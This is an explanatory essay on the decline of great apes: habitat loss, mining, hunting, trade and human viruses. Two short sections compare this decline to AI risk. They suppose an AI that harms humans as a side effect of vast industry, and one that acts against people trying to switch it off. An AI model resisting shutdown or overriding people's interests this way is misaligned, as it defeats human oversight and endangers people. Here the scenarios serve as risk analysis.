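Researchers have more often measured African apes' habitat than counted the apes. In *Recent decline in suitable environmental conditions for African great apes* (2012), Jessica Junker and colleagues started from more than 15,000 locations where the presence of apes had been confirmed. They worked out what those locations had in common, including forest cover, climate and the number of people nearby, and then mapped where similar conditions existed in the 1990s and the 2000s.

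Between the two decades, Cross River gorillas lost 59% of their suitable area, eastern gorillas 52%, western gorillas nearly a third, bonobos 29%, central chimpanzees 17% and western chimpanzees 11%. Because the model includes human population, a forest can become unsuitable when people move in, even if every tree is still there.

These percentages are a poor guide to how many apes died, because apes can disappear from forest still mapped as suitable and can survive for years in forest mapped as unsuitable. The western chimpanzee had the smallest loss of suitable area on that list, yet its population fell by about 80%. Central chimpanzees lost more suitable area, but surveys found no significant decline in their numbers.

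The damage mining does to forests is also hard to measure, because the pit is usually the smallest part of it. *Mining triggers extensive additional deforestation in sub-Saharan Africa* estimates that pits, waste heaps and similar works directly removed about 187,000 hectares of dense forest between 2001 and 2020. The additional loss around the mines, from farms, growing towns and roads, was 34 times as large. Within a kilometre of a mine, the share of forest lost was eight percentage points higher than in comparable places without one, and the effect was still detectable 20 kilometres away. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* describes how miners in the eastern Congo also live on wild meat and hunt gorillas around their camps.

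In *Threat of mining to African great apes* (2024), Junker and colleagues estimated how many apes live close enough to industrial mines to be at risk. They combined maps of ape density with the locations of working and planned mines in 17 countries. They drew a 10-kilometre zone around each site for direct effects, such as noise and lost forest, and a 50-kilometre zone for indirect effects, such as new roads and settlers. Nearly 180,000 apes, about a third of Africa's total, lived inside these zones. In Guinea the share was up to 83%, or more than 23,000 chimpanzees.

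The estimate of 180,000 exposed apes, a third of Africa's total, counts those living within 50 kilometres of a mine, including planned mines that may never open. It does not show that mining is killing them. The deforestation study could detect extra forest loss up to 20 kilometres from a mine, and a circle with a 50-kilometre radius has more than six times the area of one with a 20-kilometre radius. Many of the 180,000 therefore live where mining has little measurable effect on the trees, although hunters and settlers may travel further. The estimate is useful for deciding where to look for harm, but Junker and colleagues could find no ape survey data for 97% of the mining areas.

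*Predicting range shifts of African apes under global change scenarios* (Joana Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) combines projections of climate, land use and human population up to 2050. If apes stay within their present range, about 85% of it would become unsuitable in the best case and 94% in the worst. New areas could become suitable elsewhere, but apes spread slowly and would have to cross farmland and roads to reach them. These percentages don't measure how many apes will die by 2050, because an adult chimpanzee can live for decades in a forest that no longer supports enough young to replace it.

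### The Tapanuli orangutan

Biologists recognised the Tapanuli orangutan as a separate species only in 2017. Meijaard and several co-authors estimated in 2021 that it occupies a few per cent of the area it had in the 1890s, and the steep upland forest where it survives is probably not its best habitat. It lives in three isolated blocks in Batang Toru. The largest, the West Block, is slightly smaller than Singapore and held an estimated 581 orangutans in 2016. A major road separates it from the East Block, although wildlife bridges could reconnect the two, as the primatologist Serge Wich says in Mongabay's *Climate fueled landslides killed an estimated 58 Tapanuli orangutans study finds* (2026).

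A gold mine and a hydropower project have also required forest clearing in Batang Toru. PT Agincourt Resources operates the mine, called Martabe. PT North Sumatra Hydro Energy, which a Chinese state-owned company controls, is building the 510-megawatt hydropower plant at a cost of more than $1.6 billion.

In November 2025 Jardine Matheson, the conglomerate that indirectly controls the mine, announced plans for a new 50-hectare pit. The pit would cover 0.07% of the West Block, an area that would hold less than one orangutan at the block's average density. This measure makes almost any single project look harmless because it leaves out the others, which here include the existing mine, the dam and the road. Population models suggest that the species will die out if extra deaths stay above 1% a year, which in the West Block means about six animals a year.

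In the same month, Cyclone Senyar dropped 564 millimetres of rain on the West Block in six days. Meijaard and colleagues mapped the resulting landslides from satellite images and found that they had stripped about 8,300 hectares, nearly 12% of the block's forest. The scars covered about 200 times the area of those in a 2019 image, and they will provide almost no food for orangutans for at least five to ten years. The estimated 58 orangutan deaths equal about ten years of extra losses at the 1% limit, although only one carcass has been documented.

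Most of the evidence suggests that extreme rain, rather than the mine or the dam, caused these deaths. Almost all of the West Block was forested before the storm, and most of the landslides were in primary forest. Once enough rain falls on slopes that steep, even old forest can't hold the soil. Climate change had made the region's extreme rainfall an estimated 9% to 50% heavier, so much of the human contribution probably came from people burning fuel far from Sumatra.

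The flooding downstream was part of a disaster that killed at least 1,200 people in Sumatra, and the government, environmentalists and other experts said deforestation had played a role, according to The Star's *Indonesia revokes permits of 28 firms after deadly floods* (2026). Satellite images also showed landslides above and below several industrial sites. The dam's access road looked especially bad, with logs on the riverbank that the flood later carried away, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia license revocations over forestry violations likely include Batang Toru project*.

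At first the government stopped both projects. The mine suspended work in December 2025, and on 20 January 2026 the government announced that it would revoke the permits of 28 companies. Eco-Business' *Indonesia scraps permits of firms blamed for worsening Sumatra floods, landslides* lists the mine's and the dam's operators among them, but also quotes a ministry as saying the dam was still strategically important for renewable energy. Petromindo's *Bahlil* (2026) reports that three weeks later the energy minister said his ministry had never formally revoked the mine's permit.

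In March the Environment Ministry let the mine resume. Agincourt paid 200 billion rupiah, roughly $12 million, according to The Jakarta Post's *Analysis Martabe compromise Agincourt pays Rp 200b to resume gold mining* (2026). Christina and Widianto reported in *Indonesia’s Agincourt says it can resume operations after government lifts sanctions* that the government had also given the dam clearance. The mine's owners planned to restart in mid-May, but in June Agincourt would not say whether mining had fully resumed.

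The storm that killed the orangutans also toppled five transmission towers, and the government responded by speeding up the dam's launch to support Sumatra's strained grid, according to Karyza's *Batang Toru hydropower plant fast-tracked to stabilize Sumatra’s fragile grid* (2026). Shangbao Indonesia's *巴塘托鲁水电站即将投入运营 提升苏门答腊电力供应* (2026) reported that by October the island's power reserve was only about 4%, against an ideal of 15% to 20%, and that the developer was running tests and preparing to fill the reservoir. In mid-November, operations were due to start on 1 January 2027, according to Liputan6's *PLTA Batang Toru Bakal Beroperasi 1 Januari 2027* (2026).

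In July 2026 the Forestry Ministry said that Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutan numbers had fallen by nearly 20%, and a deputy minister blamed fragmented habitat and disasters such as the recent floods (Gunawan, 2026, *Sumatran, Tapanuli orangutan populations down nearly 20%, Forestry Ministry says*). The figure is close to the 19.5% decline that Hadi and colleagues found for Sumatran orangutans. If it comes from the same surveys, which ended in 2023, the floods can't explain it, and the landslide deaths would be an additional loss.

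### Indifference and accepted harm

People often say that humans destroy ape habitat out of indifference. One way to test this is to ask whether someone would have decided differently if no apes had lived there. Someone who buys biscuits made with palm oil would not, and neither would most of the people whose emissions made the rain over Batang Toru heavier, who may never have heard of a Tapanuli orangutan. Many mining companies may be similarly indifferent, although the missing survey data could also mean that they have counted apes and withheld the results.

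Campaigners had fought the dam for years, and in 2020 William Laurance, Serge Wich and colleagues published a paper titled *Tapanuli orangutan endangered by Sumatran hydropower scheme*. The government knew about the risk, so "indifference" is the wrong word for the decisions about the dam. It stopped the work at one point, though mainly because of the floods, and then decided that Sumatra needed the electricity. The two companies in the forest also differ in how much attention they pay to the apes. Wich says that the gold mine is working with orangutan conservation groups but that, as far as he knows, the hydropower project is not.

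Some developers accept in writing that their projects will harm apes. *Great Apes and Biodiversity Offset Projects in Africa* discusses offsets, in which a developer compensates for damage in one place by protecting or restoring habitat in another. A company that arranges an offset for chimpanzees has predicted that its project will harm them and decided to go ahead.

It makes little difference to apes in the path of a project whether the developer ignored them or decided they mattered less than the project, but it matters to anyone trying to help them. A company that has never surveyed the apes on its site might move a road once it learns where they are. A government that already knows will probably change its plans only if it has a cheaper source of electricity or faces a law it can't easily set aside.

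### Competition without hostility

Several writers on AI risk have this kind of harm in mind. In a short film that the Guardian released in 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared advanced AI to people building roads. People don't hate animals, he said, but they don't ask animals' permission before building a highway between two cities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that an AI that didn't hate people could still kill them because it had another use for their atoms.

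People have destroyed a great deal of ape habitat without any hostility to apes, which supports the basic claim that a dominant group can do serious harm without meaning to. For the same thing to happen to humans, an AI's goals would have to require so much of the land, energy or materials people depend on that too little was left for them, and people would have to be unable to stop it. Orangutans were easy to displace because they need forest, whereas humans can live almost anywhere they can grow or import food. To displace humans, an AI would have to take much more, or damage something everybody shares, such as the climate.

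That second kind of damage deserves more attention than the highway comparison gives it. Around African mines, people cleared 34 times as much forest outside the mine sites as on them, and on Borneo most of the orangutans lost had lived in forest that was still standing. If an AI built industry on a huge scale, pollution, heat, and competition for water and power could likewise harm people far more than the loss of the land under its buildings.

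An AI could harm people even if it understood the consequences. It would know where people live, just as the Indonesian government knew where the orangutans were when it approved the dam.

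## Hunting and killing, and why a small extra death rate is enough

Most of the orangutans that Borneo lost between 1999 and 2015 lived in forest that was still standing, and hunting is the most likely cause. Serge Wich, who worked on the study that found this, calls killing "likely the number one threat to orangutans", as Bower reports in *In Borneo, hunting emerges as a key threat to endangered orangutans*. CITES also names poaching as the most significant threat to most great apes, although every country with wild great apes bans it.

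Hunters shoot apes for meat. Suppliers of the pet and zoo trade kill mothers to take their infants, and farmers kill apes that eat their crops. Hunters also set wire snares for antelope and pigs, and an ape that steps in one may lose a hand or foot, or die of the wound. The snare deaths are accidental, but in the other cases somebody decides to kill or capture an ape, so indifference alone can't explain what humans do to apes.

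### How slowly great apes breed

*The slow ape* (van Noordwijk, Utami Atmoko and colleagues, 2018) combined birth records from seven long-term study sites on Borneo and Sumatra. A female orangutan has her first infant at about 15. If an infant survives, the next is born 7.6 years later on average, the longest gap known in any mammal. Even in zoos, with steady food and vets, the gap is about 5.5 years. A wild female who lives to 50 therefore has about five infants, only two or three of them daughters.

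Orangutans have managed with so few births because few of them die young. About 94% of females survive to the age of first birth, the highest share reported for any mammal in natural conditions. Van Noordwijk and colleagues note that human populations seem to have reached the same level of infant survival only in the twentieth century. In many species, more of the young survive once hunters have thinned out the adults, but orangutans have little room to make up for hunting this way because nearly all their young females survive already.

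It is hard to say how fast an orangutan population can grow. In CPSG's *Orangutan Population and Habitat Viability Assessment* (2004), specialists on the Sumatran species entered birth and death rates based on field data into a computer model. The simulated population shrank even with plentiful food, and it died out in every run. The specialists judged this unrealistic and adjusted the rates, partly by shortening the gap between births from eight years to six. The revised population grew by 1.5% a year in good conditions and shrank by 0.2% a year in crowded ones. The 1.5% figure is therefore based partly on the specialists' judgement about what growth must be possible.

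Gorilla populations can grow faster. After 2003, the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes increased by 3.7% a year, according to CITES, but they had guards and vets looking after them.

### The arithmetic of decline

Two rates are enough for a simple model of a hunted population. Let *r* be the rate at which it would grow if people killed none of its members, and *h* the extra share that people kill each year. Then:

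net growth = *r* − *h*

halving time = ln 2 ÷ (*h* − *r*), when *h* is larger than *r*

Suppose an ape population would grow by 2% a year without hunting (*r*), and people kill 5% of it a year (*h*). It then shrinks by 3% a year and halves in about 23 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.03). After about 77 years, 90% of the apes are gone. In a forest with 1,000 apes, killing 5% a year means roughly one death a week, which people living nearby might not find remarkable.

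A population can withstand killing at a rate of at most *r*, which is tiny for orangutans. Marshall, Lacy and colleagues (2009), in *Orangutan population biology, life history, and conservation*, used more detailed models and concluded that orangutans are especially prone to local extinction from hunting because they live at low densities, grow slowly and seldom reproduce. Massingham, Meijaard and colleagues, in *Killing of orangutans in Kalimantan* (2023), report the limit from this line of research as 1% of adults a year in poor habitat and 2% in good habitat.

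A later simulation supports these limits. *Capacity for recovery in Bornean orangutan populations* (Seaman, Voigt and colleagues, 2024) modelled individual females being born, moving between patches of forest, breeding and dying, with a fixed share of the population removed each year for 250 years. With *r* set to 1.4%, the simple formula matches the simulated declines well. For example, at a removal rate of 2%, the formula predicts a loss of 78% and the simulation gave 76%.

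| Removed each year | Simulated change after 250 years | Simple formula with *r* = 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Up 123–159%, limited by available forest | Doubles in 50 years at first |
| 1% | Up 60–71% | Doubles in about 170 years |
| 2% | Down 76% | Halves in about 115 years |
| 4% | Down more than 99% | Halves in 27 years |
| 10% | Extinct | Halves in 8 years |

Removing 1% of orangutans each year lets the population grow slowly, while removing 2% eventually empties most of the forest. Seaman and colleagues think the true removal rate on Borneo is probably above 5%. They count orangutans that rescuers catch and move elsewhere as well as those that people kill. The estimate depends heavily on how many removals go unrecorded. The known cases imply a rate of 2% if 6.2% of all removals are recorded, but 10% if only 1.2% are.

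The observed decline offers a rough check. Orangutan density on Borneo fell by about a third in around 12 years, or 3.2% a year. If *r* is 1.4%, killing and forest clearing together must have caused extra losses of about 4.6% a year. A rate above 5% for removals alone looks a little high, but even half that rate would still shrink the population.

The formula assumes that people kill a constant share of the apes. If they kill a constant number instead, the decline speeds up. With *r* at 2%, a population of 1,000 that loses 50 animals a year to killing halves in 14 years and disappears in about 26. Recovery is slow in either case. Growing at 2% a year, an ape population that has lost 80% of its members needs 80 years to regain them.

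### Hunting in Gabon

In *Catastrophic ape decline in western equatorial Africa* (2003), Walsh, Abernethy and colleagues estimated that the number of gorillas and chimpanzees in Gabon fell by 56% between 1983 and 2000, or 4.7% a year. The range for the total decline was 35% to 70%. They compared nest counts from 1981–1983 with counts from 1998–2002, for which teams walked about 5,000 kilometres. Conservationists had long assumed that the apes were fairly safe because about 80% of the country's original forest was still there. Walsh and colleagues inferred that apes had also declined sharply in the neighbouring Republic of Congo, which had more rural people and faster deforestation, but they surveyed only Gabon.

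Ebola was killing apes in the same period, so Walsh and colleagues used geography to separate its effects from those of hunting. Commercial hunters work near roads and sell to towns, which should make apes scarcest near cities. Ebola had struck hardest in remote forest. Distance from the nearest of Gabon's four main cities explained 61% of the variation in how often the teams found groups of nests.

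Minkébé, a roadless forest about the size of Belgium, had the opposite pattern. Surveyors found 75 groups of nests along 20 kilometres there in 1991, but by 2000 they found only 91 along more than 2,700 kilometres, a drop of about 99% per kilometre. Hunting was an unlikely cause in such a remote place, and local hunters had found large numbers of dead apes. In other remote forests that had lost their apes, elephant dung was still as common as in the late 1980s, which also suggests that few poachers had been there.

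Walsh and colleagues concluded that commercial hunting was the main cause of the decline nationwide. The evidence is indirect, because distance from a city also reflects farming and other disturbance, but with so much forest intact it is hard to think of a better explanation. The true decline may have been larger than 56%, because the later teams went to places where they expected to find many large mammals.

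However, the forecast that Gabon's apes would decline by 4.7% a year, losing another 80% within 33 years, looks too pessimistic. Across the wider region, western lowland gorillas declined by only 2.7% a year between 2005 and 2013, and central chimpanzees showed no clear decline. CITES explains that a male gorilla stands and defends his family against hunters, which makes the whole group easier to shoot, whereas chimpanzees slip away.

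Logging companies made much of this hunting possible without taking part in it. Their roads and trucks let organised groups of hunters reach distant forest and carry meat to towns, where people with wages could buy it. In remote villages, wild meat cost about a third as much as chicken, beef or fish, but in the capital, Libreville, it cost 50% more than they did.

Few customers asked for ape meat in particular. Of 98 people interviewed in Libreville, 41 named gorilla as a meat they did not eat. Hunters earned most of their money from faster-breeding animals, and Walsh and colleagues calculate that a forest can sustain 10 to 50 times more meat from the species that markets prefer than from chimpanzees. Scarcity therefore gives apes little protection. Someone who hunted only gorillas would stop when they became hard to find, but a hunter who lives off antelope keeps returning to the forest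 and can shoot the last gorilla by chance.

### Who kills orangutans, and why

*Quantifying Killing of Orangutans and Human-Orangutan Conflict in Kalimantan, Indonesia* (Meijaard, Buchori and colleagues, 2011) was the first study to measure orangutan killing in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. It used interviews with 6,983 people in 687 villages. Interviewers first showed people photographs of local animals, and the analysis left out the 17% who could not reliably recognise an orangutan. Of the rest who answered the question about killing, 4.9% said they had killed at least one orangutan.

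Several people in a village might be describing the same killing, so the researchers calculated the previous year's total in two ways. Treating every report as a separate killing gave about 1,750 deaths across the orangutan's range in Kalimantan, and averaging the reports within each village gave about 785. People's accounts of their own lifetime kills gave about 2,540 a year. The estimates leave out two men who claimed to have killed 70 and 100 orangutans. Other respondents may also have exaggerated, or hidden killings because they are illegal.

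Meijaard and colleagues estimated that people were killing between 0.9% and 3.6% of female orangutans a year. They seem to have divided the number of females killed by the whole population, including males. Dividing by females alone would double the rates. But they also assumed that only 42,500 orangutans lived in Kalimantan, and the IUCN later estimated about 105,000 for all of Borneo. Using the larger figure would roughly cancel the doubling, leaving the rates around or above the limit of 1% to 2%.

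Meijaard, Buchori and colleagues (2012), in *Correction*, re-analysed the survey after removing duplicated data. Massingham and colleagues cite the same survey as showing that up to 1,357 orangutans were killed in 2007, and about 2,882 a year over the respondents' lifetimes. They interviewed 431 people in 79 of the same villages about a decade later and found that killing had continued, with no clear sign of a decrease. Their survey could detect whether people in a village had killed orangutans, but not how many.

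Most people who had killed an orangutan had killed only one or a few in their lives. But in NRDC's *Borneo Has Lost Half of Its Orangutans in Recent Years*, Maria Voigt says the population can collapse if a thousand villages each kill one orangutan a year. The orangutan's range in Kalimantan includes 1,717 villages, and people in each could reasonably regard their own village's killing as a rare event.

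When Meijaard and colleagues asked why people in the village had killed orangutans, 54% of the answers were food, 14% self-defence and 10% crop damage. Very few people mentioned selling infants. Among those who had killed an orangutan themselves, only 14% said it was for food and 41% gave no known reason, perhaps because most people knew the law protected orangutans. Some said the animal had been caught in a trap or killed by a tree that loggers felled. Davis, Mengersen and colleagues (2013), in *It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans*, also found that most killers had reasons unrelated to conflict.

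Conflict over crops still raises the risk. Among people who had seen an orangutan near their village, 23% of those who reported crop raiding had killed one, compared with 7% of the others. Villagers reported more raiding where there were oil palm, rice or pulpwood plantations, so clearing forest can lead to killing as well as hunger. Hunting was more common in forested uplands, especially among people who went into the forest to log, hunt or mine.

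On Sumatra, habitat loss seems to matter more. It explained about three quarters of the differences in decline between populations, according to Mongabay's *Major orangutan study finds Sumatran population fell nearly 20%* (2026). But orangutan numbers kept falling after forest loss slowed by about a third, and some populations shrank much faster than their forest. Batu Ardan, a small forest south of the main orangutan range, lost 40% of its orangutans in 12 years. Government records from the region list 15 orangutans with air-rifle wounds between 2012 and 2024.

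### War and mining camps in the eastern Congo

Grauer's gorilla declined so quickly because a war brought guns and hungry people into its forests. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, hundreds of thousands of refugees crossed into what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a civil war followed from 1996 to 2003. Armed groups took over many of the small mines where people dig for minerals by hand. The miners and fighters, far from any village, preferred to hunt large animals. Gorillas provide a lot of meat, travel on the ground in groups and leave trails that are easy to follow.

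Surveys in 1994 and 1995 estimated that there were 16,900 Grauer's gorillas. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* put the number at 3,800 two decades later, a fall of 77%. Much of the region was too dangerous for a standard survey, so the study combined ordinary nest counts with records that park rangers and local people made on patrol. Signs of gorillas declined by 82% to 100% at six of ten sites, but by only 5% to 10% at three others. At Tshivanga, in the highlands of Kahuzi-Biega National Park, half the gorillas died in the 1990s, but the population recovered once guards could work there again.

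The total of 3,800 was very uncertain, with a range of 1,280 to 9,050. The newer figure from Senckenberg, just under 7,000, falls within that range and lowers the estimated decline to about 60%. Population growth can explain little of the difference. Even at the Virunga gorillas' growth rate of 3.7% a year, a population would need about 17 years to grow from 3,800 to 7,000, so the earlier estimate was probably too low.

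The revision doesn't change the explanation much. A loss of 60% in 20 years is about 4.6% a year. If this gorilla population could otherwise have grown by 2% a year, people must have been causing the deaths of 6% to 7% of the gorillas each year. The older estimate implies more than 9%.

### The trade in live apes

Adult apes are worth most as meat or body parts, but infants sell for much more alive and are easier to smuggle. To get one, a hunter usually has to kill its mother, and sometimes other group members who defend it. The population then loses a breeding female, her future young and the infant, even if the infant survives the journey.

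AllAfrica's *Great Apes Are Humans' Closest Relatives* (2025), an analysis by Matyas Liptovszky of the University of Nottingham, cites a United Nations estimate that about 22,000 great apes disappeared from the wild between 2005 and 2011. The estimate presumably covers only losses linked to trade, because Borneo alone lost far more orangutans in those years. That is roughly 3,000 a year, well under 1% of all great apes, so trade is a minor cause of decline overall, though it can be serious for a small population.

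CITES effectively bans commercial trade in great apes. Zoos may still exchange animals born in captivity, and traffickers exploit this exception with permits that describe wild-caught apes as captive-bred. In the late 2000s Guinea reportedly exported some 150 chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas to China, although it had no known facility that bred them. In 2015 the authorities arrested Ansoumane Doumbouya, who had headed the Guinean office responsible for the permits. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for selling fraudulent permits, and the president later pardoned him.

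In September 2025 CITES officials visited Vantara, a private animal collection in India that reportedly holds nearly 150,000 animals. Their report raised concerns about its imports. Vantara had acquired chimpanzees recorded as captive animals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Middle East, though Liptovszky knows of no facility in either place that breeds them. It had also acquired a Tapanuli orangutan from Indonesia, a bonobo from Iraq and a mountain gorilla from Haiti. The global zoo database lists no mountain gorillas.

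Before the visit, India's Supreme Court had cleared Vantara of wrongdoing over its imports. Vantara says that CITES also found its transfers legitimate and transparent. An animal's papers may misstate its species or origin without the buyer's knowledge, so doubtful papers don't establish who broke the law, and a permit is weak evidence of where an ape came from.

### What killing apes suggests about AI

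The usual warning about AI, in which people die as a by-product of some larger project, is more like forest clearing and snares than hunting. In the survey by Meijaard and colleagues, 46% of people who had experienced conflict over crops tried to chase or scare the orangutan away, but 5% killed it or tried to. Killing over crops suggests that an AI could also act against people who got in its way, for example by trying to switch it off, even if it had no other reason to harm them. The parallels with hunting for meat and capturing infants are weaker, because an AI doesn't eat and has no obvious use for a human child.

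Humans would also take much longer to die out at the same rate of loss, because there are more than eight billion of them. At a net loss of 3% a year, a population of 8,000 apes falls to 1,000 in about 70 years, while eight billion people would take more than 500 years to reach the same number. Humans do not breed much faster than apes, and world population grew by only about 2% a year at its fastest, in the 1960s.

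## Diseases that apes catch from people

Researchers, guides, vets and tourists get closer to wild apes than almost anyone else. Few of them want to hurt apes, but some carry viruses that cause a runny nose in people and can cause fatal pneumonia in chimpanzees.

### Why apes catch human colds

To infect a cell, a virus must attach to a particular protein on the cell's surface, called a receptor. Closely related species tend to have similar receptors. Poliovirus attaches to one called CD155 and can infect chimpanzees and gorillas as well as people, according to *Is it time to switch to a formulation other than the live attenuated poliovirus vaccine*. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), the main cause of pneumonia in human infants, was originally named "chimpanzee coryza agent" after a laboratory colony of chimpanzees with coughs and runny noses, according to *Human-Borne Pathogens*.

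Human viruses can spread among apes without evolving any further. *Outbreaks of human respiratory syncytial virus in wild gorillas* (Jochum, Singa-Niatou and colleagues, 2026) examines three gorilla groups in the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo that caught RSV in 2019. In the two groups where the researchers could compare viruses from different gorillas, the sequences were identical and fell within the range of known human strains.

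Apes are similar enough to people to catch human respiratory viruses, but they lack some human defences. *Lethal Respiratory Disease Associated with Human Rhinovirus C in Wild Chimpanzees* (Scully, Basnet and colleagues, 2018) describes a cold virus that killed five of about 56 chimpanzees at Kanyawara, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, in 2013. One version of the gene for the virus's receptor makes cells bind about ten times as much virus as a safer version does. Many people have the safer version, which probably spread about 8,000 years ago and is unknown in any other primate. All 41 Kanyawara chimpanzees tested had only the risky version, as did 24 others from across Africa. Human adults have also built up immunity through childhood colds, whereas most wild apes are first exposed to these viruses during an outbreak.

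### The proof from Taï

Researchers began habituating chimpanzees in Taï National Park, Ivory Coast, in 1982. In May 1999 all 32 members of one community fell ill and six died, according to *An ounce of prevention is better*. People were the likely source, but nobody had proof until Sophie Köndgen and colleagues published *Pandemic human viruses cause decline of endangered great apes* in 2008. In tissue from chimpanzees that had died in three outbreaks, they found RSV and human metapneumovirus, both common causes of childhood colds. The strains closely resembled ones then infecting people as far away as China and Argentina, according to the Max Planck Society's *Great Apes endangered by human viruses*. The chimpanzees very probably caught them from people.

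The deaths at Taï also rose and fell with how intensively researchers were observing the chimpanzees. Goldberg (2008), in *Commentary on "Pandemic Human Viruses Cause Decline of Endangered Great Apes"*, took this as a sign that researchers and tourists were the likely source. But Goldberg also pointed to a chimpanzee community at the edge of Kibale that was still large and apparently healthy, even though tourists had visited it intensively since the early 1990s. Frequent contact clearly raises the risk, but some groups have it for decades without a disaster.

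The worst of the Taï outbreaks came in November 2009. *Evidence for Human Streptococcus pneumoniae in wild and captive chimpanzees* (Köndgen, Calvignac-Spencer and colleagues, 2017) reports that 32 of the 37 chimpanzees in one community developed severe symptoms and that about 14 died, eight adults and six infants. RSV infected their lungs, then bacteria multiplied there and caused pneumonia. The bacteria were probably human too, because they closely matched strains from people in Kenya and the Gambia and resisted a widely used drug that nobody had ever given to the Taï chimpanzees.

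Vets darted 12 of the sick chimpanzees with long-acting penicillin, and nine survived. If all 14 deaths were among the 32 chimpanzees with symptoms, about 11 of the 20 untreated animals died. The treatment may well have helped, but the numbers are small and the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, infants may have been harder to dart.

### From a child's cold to 25 deaths

Nobody has observed an infection pass from a known person to a known ape, but research at Kibale National Park suggests a likely route, from local children to adults who work in the park and then to chimpanzees. For *Common cold viruses circulating in children threaten wild chimpanzees* (2024), Weary, Pappas and colleagues took nasal swabs roughly once a month from 234 children living near the park and 30 adults who worked in it. About 26% of the children's swabs and 9% of the adults' tested positive for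 a respiratory infection. Of the positive swabs, 13% of the children's and 67% of the adults' came from people with no symptoms. Infections peaked in June and September, when schools reopened.

A child may catch a cold at school and give it to a parent who feels well and goes to work among the chimpanzees. The evidence for this route is strongest for rhinoviruses, the most common cold viruses, which caused most of the infections without symptoms. It is weaker for metapneumovirus, which the researchers found in 13 children's swabs but in none from adults.

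Metapneumovirus caused Kibale's deadliest recorded outbreak. It began on 31 December 2016 at Ngogo, a community of 205 chimpanzees deep in the forest. Negrey, Reddy and colleagues (2019) report in *Simultaneous outbreaks of respiratory disease in wild chimpanzees* that the animals coughed, sneezed, struggled to breathe and lost a lot of weight. About 44% of those observed had symptoms. By 8 February, 25 had died. Infants and chimpanzees over 30 were at greatest risk. Some infants also died later because they had lost their mothers. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chimps are dying of the common cold* describes a baby that clung to the body of its mother, Stella, and died afterwards.

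Negrey and colleagues estimated that each sick chimpanzee at Ngogo infected 1.27 others early in the outbreak. Epidemiologists call this number R₀. In a simple model in which all members of a group mix freely and none is immune, the share that eventually catches the infection is the solution to:

share infected = 1 − e^(−R₀ × share infected)

With an R₀ of 1.27, about 40% of the group eventually catches the virus. With 1.83, the estimate for the 2013 Kanyawara outbreak, about 74% does. Both R₀ values are ordinary for a human cold, but one infected visitor can make much of a group ill. Once the virus is spreading, people can do little to slow it, because chimpanzees won't wear masks or keep apart. Prevention therefore has to focus on the first infection.

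During the same weeks, 69% of the chimpanzees at Kanyawara, ten kilometres away, also fell ill. Laboratory tests found a different human virus there, although researchers had at first assumed that one disease was spreading through the park. The Kanyawara virus killed none of the chimpanzees directly, but other chimpanzees attacked and killed a weakened female as she was recovering. A high infection rate is therefore a poor guide to how many apes will die.

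| Group and year | Cause | Fell ill | Died | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorillas, Rwanda, 1988 | Measles-like disease | 81% | 10% | Weary and colleagues |
| Chimpanzees, Taï, 1999 | RSV | 100% | 19% | *An ounce of prevention is better* |
| Chimpanzees, Taï, 2009 | RSV and bacteria | 86% | About 38% | Köndgen and colleagues |
| Chimpanzees, Kanyawara, 2013 | Rhinovirus C | About 71% in the worst phase | 9% | Scully and colleagues |
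| Chimpanzees, Ngogo, 2016–2017 | Metapneumovirus | 44% | 12% | Negrey and colleagues |
| Chimpanzees, Kanyawara, 2016–2017 | Human respirovirus 3 | 69% | None directly | Negrey and colleagues |
| Three gorilla groups, Congo basin, 2019 | RSV | 76% | None | Jochum and colleagues |
| Chimpanzees, Kanyawara, 2023 | Metapneumovirus | 28% | 5% | Weary and colleagues |

Apes breed slowly, so a community takes years to recover from the deadlier outbreaks. A community that grows by 2% a year needs six or seven years to replace a loss like Ngogo's, and about 24 years to replace one like that at Taï in 2009.

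### Polio at Gombe

The best-known early outbreak struck the chimpanzees of Gombe, Tanzania, in 1966, six years after Jane Goodall began studying them. Six died and at least six others were paralysed for life, according to Mugisha, Pauli and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of poliovirus antibody titers in orally vaccinated semi-captive chimpanzees in Uganda*. The disease was probably polio, though the evidence is from symptoms and later studies of skeletons, not tests for the virus.

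Polio was then common among people in the area, so they were the likely source. The virus could have come from villagers rather than researchers, because villagers lived just north and south of the park and shared its water, and poliovirus spreads through faeces. In 1964, a similar outbreak at Beni, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, left at least seven of 48 chimpanzees with weakened limbs. Kortlandt (1996), in *An epidemic of limb paresis (polio?) among the chimpanzee population at Beni*, recalled that laboratory and field workers in Africa had until recently seldom taken precautions against infecting chimpanzees.

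### Ebola and anthrax

Some of the diseases that kill apes come from sources other than people. Apes catch Ebola from other wild animals, probably bats, and from one another. A single outbreak killed 5,000 gorillas, according to a 2006 paper by Bermejo and colleagues that Goldberg cites. That is almost five times the number of mountain gorillas alive today. Ebola is also probably why apes nearly vanished from the remote Minkébé forest in Gabon. Anthrax occurs naturally at Taï, where an anthrax-like disease killed an adult female chimpanzee called Xena in 2011.

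The known deaths from respiratory outbreaks are far fewer. *Risk factors for respiratory illness in a community of wild chimpanzees* lists about 74 deaths at five sites over half a century. Adding those at Ngogo and at Taï in 2009 brings the total to roughly 110. Researchers can miss deaths in groups that nobody follows, but those groups meet fewer people. Human colds are a serious danger to habituated apes but account for only a small part of the general decline.

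People can make it harder for apes to recover from a disease, even one that people did not bring. Suppose Ebola kills half of a population that would normally grow by 2% a year. The population would recover in about 35 years if people left it alone, and in about 70 years if hunters killed 1% of the apes a year. If hunters killed 2% a year, it would never recover. Where farms and roads surround a forest, apes from elsewhere can't easily move in to replace the dead. A small population may also die out in an outbreak that a large one would survive.

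### Masks, distance and quarantine

Under current IUCN guidelines, people should stay out of the forest when they feel ill, keep at least ten metres from apes and spend 14 days in quarantine before a first visit. Many sites also require masks, clean boots and vaccinations. Weary and colleagues point out that screening for symptoms won't stop infected adults who feel well. Masks, distance and quarantine don't depend on anyone noticing an illness, so they should matter more.

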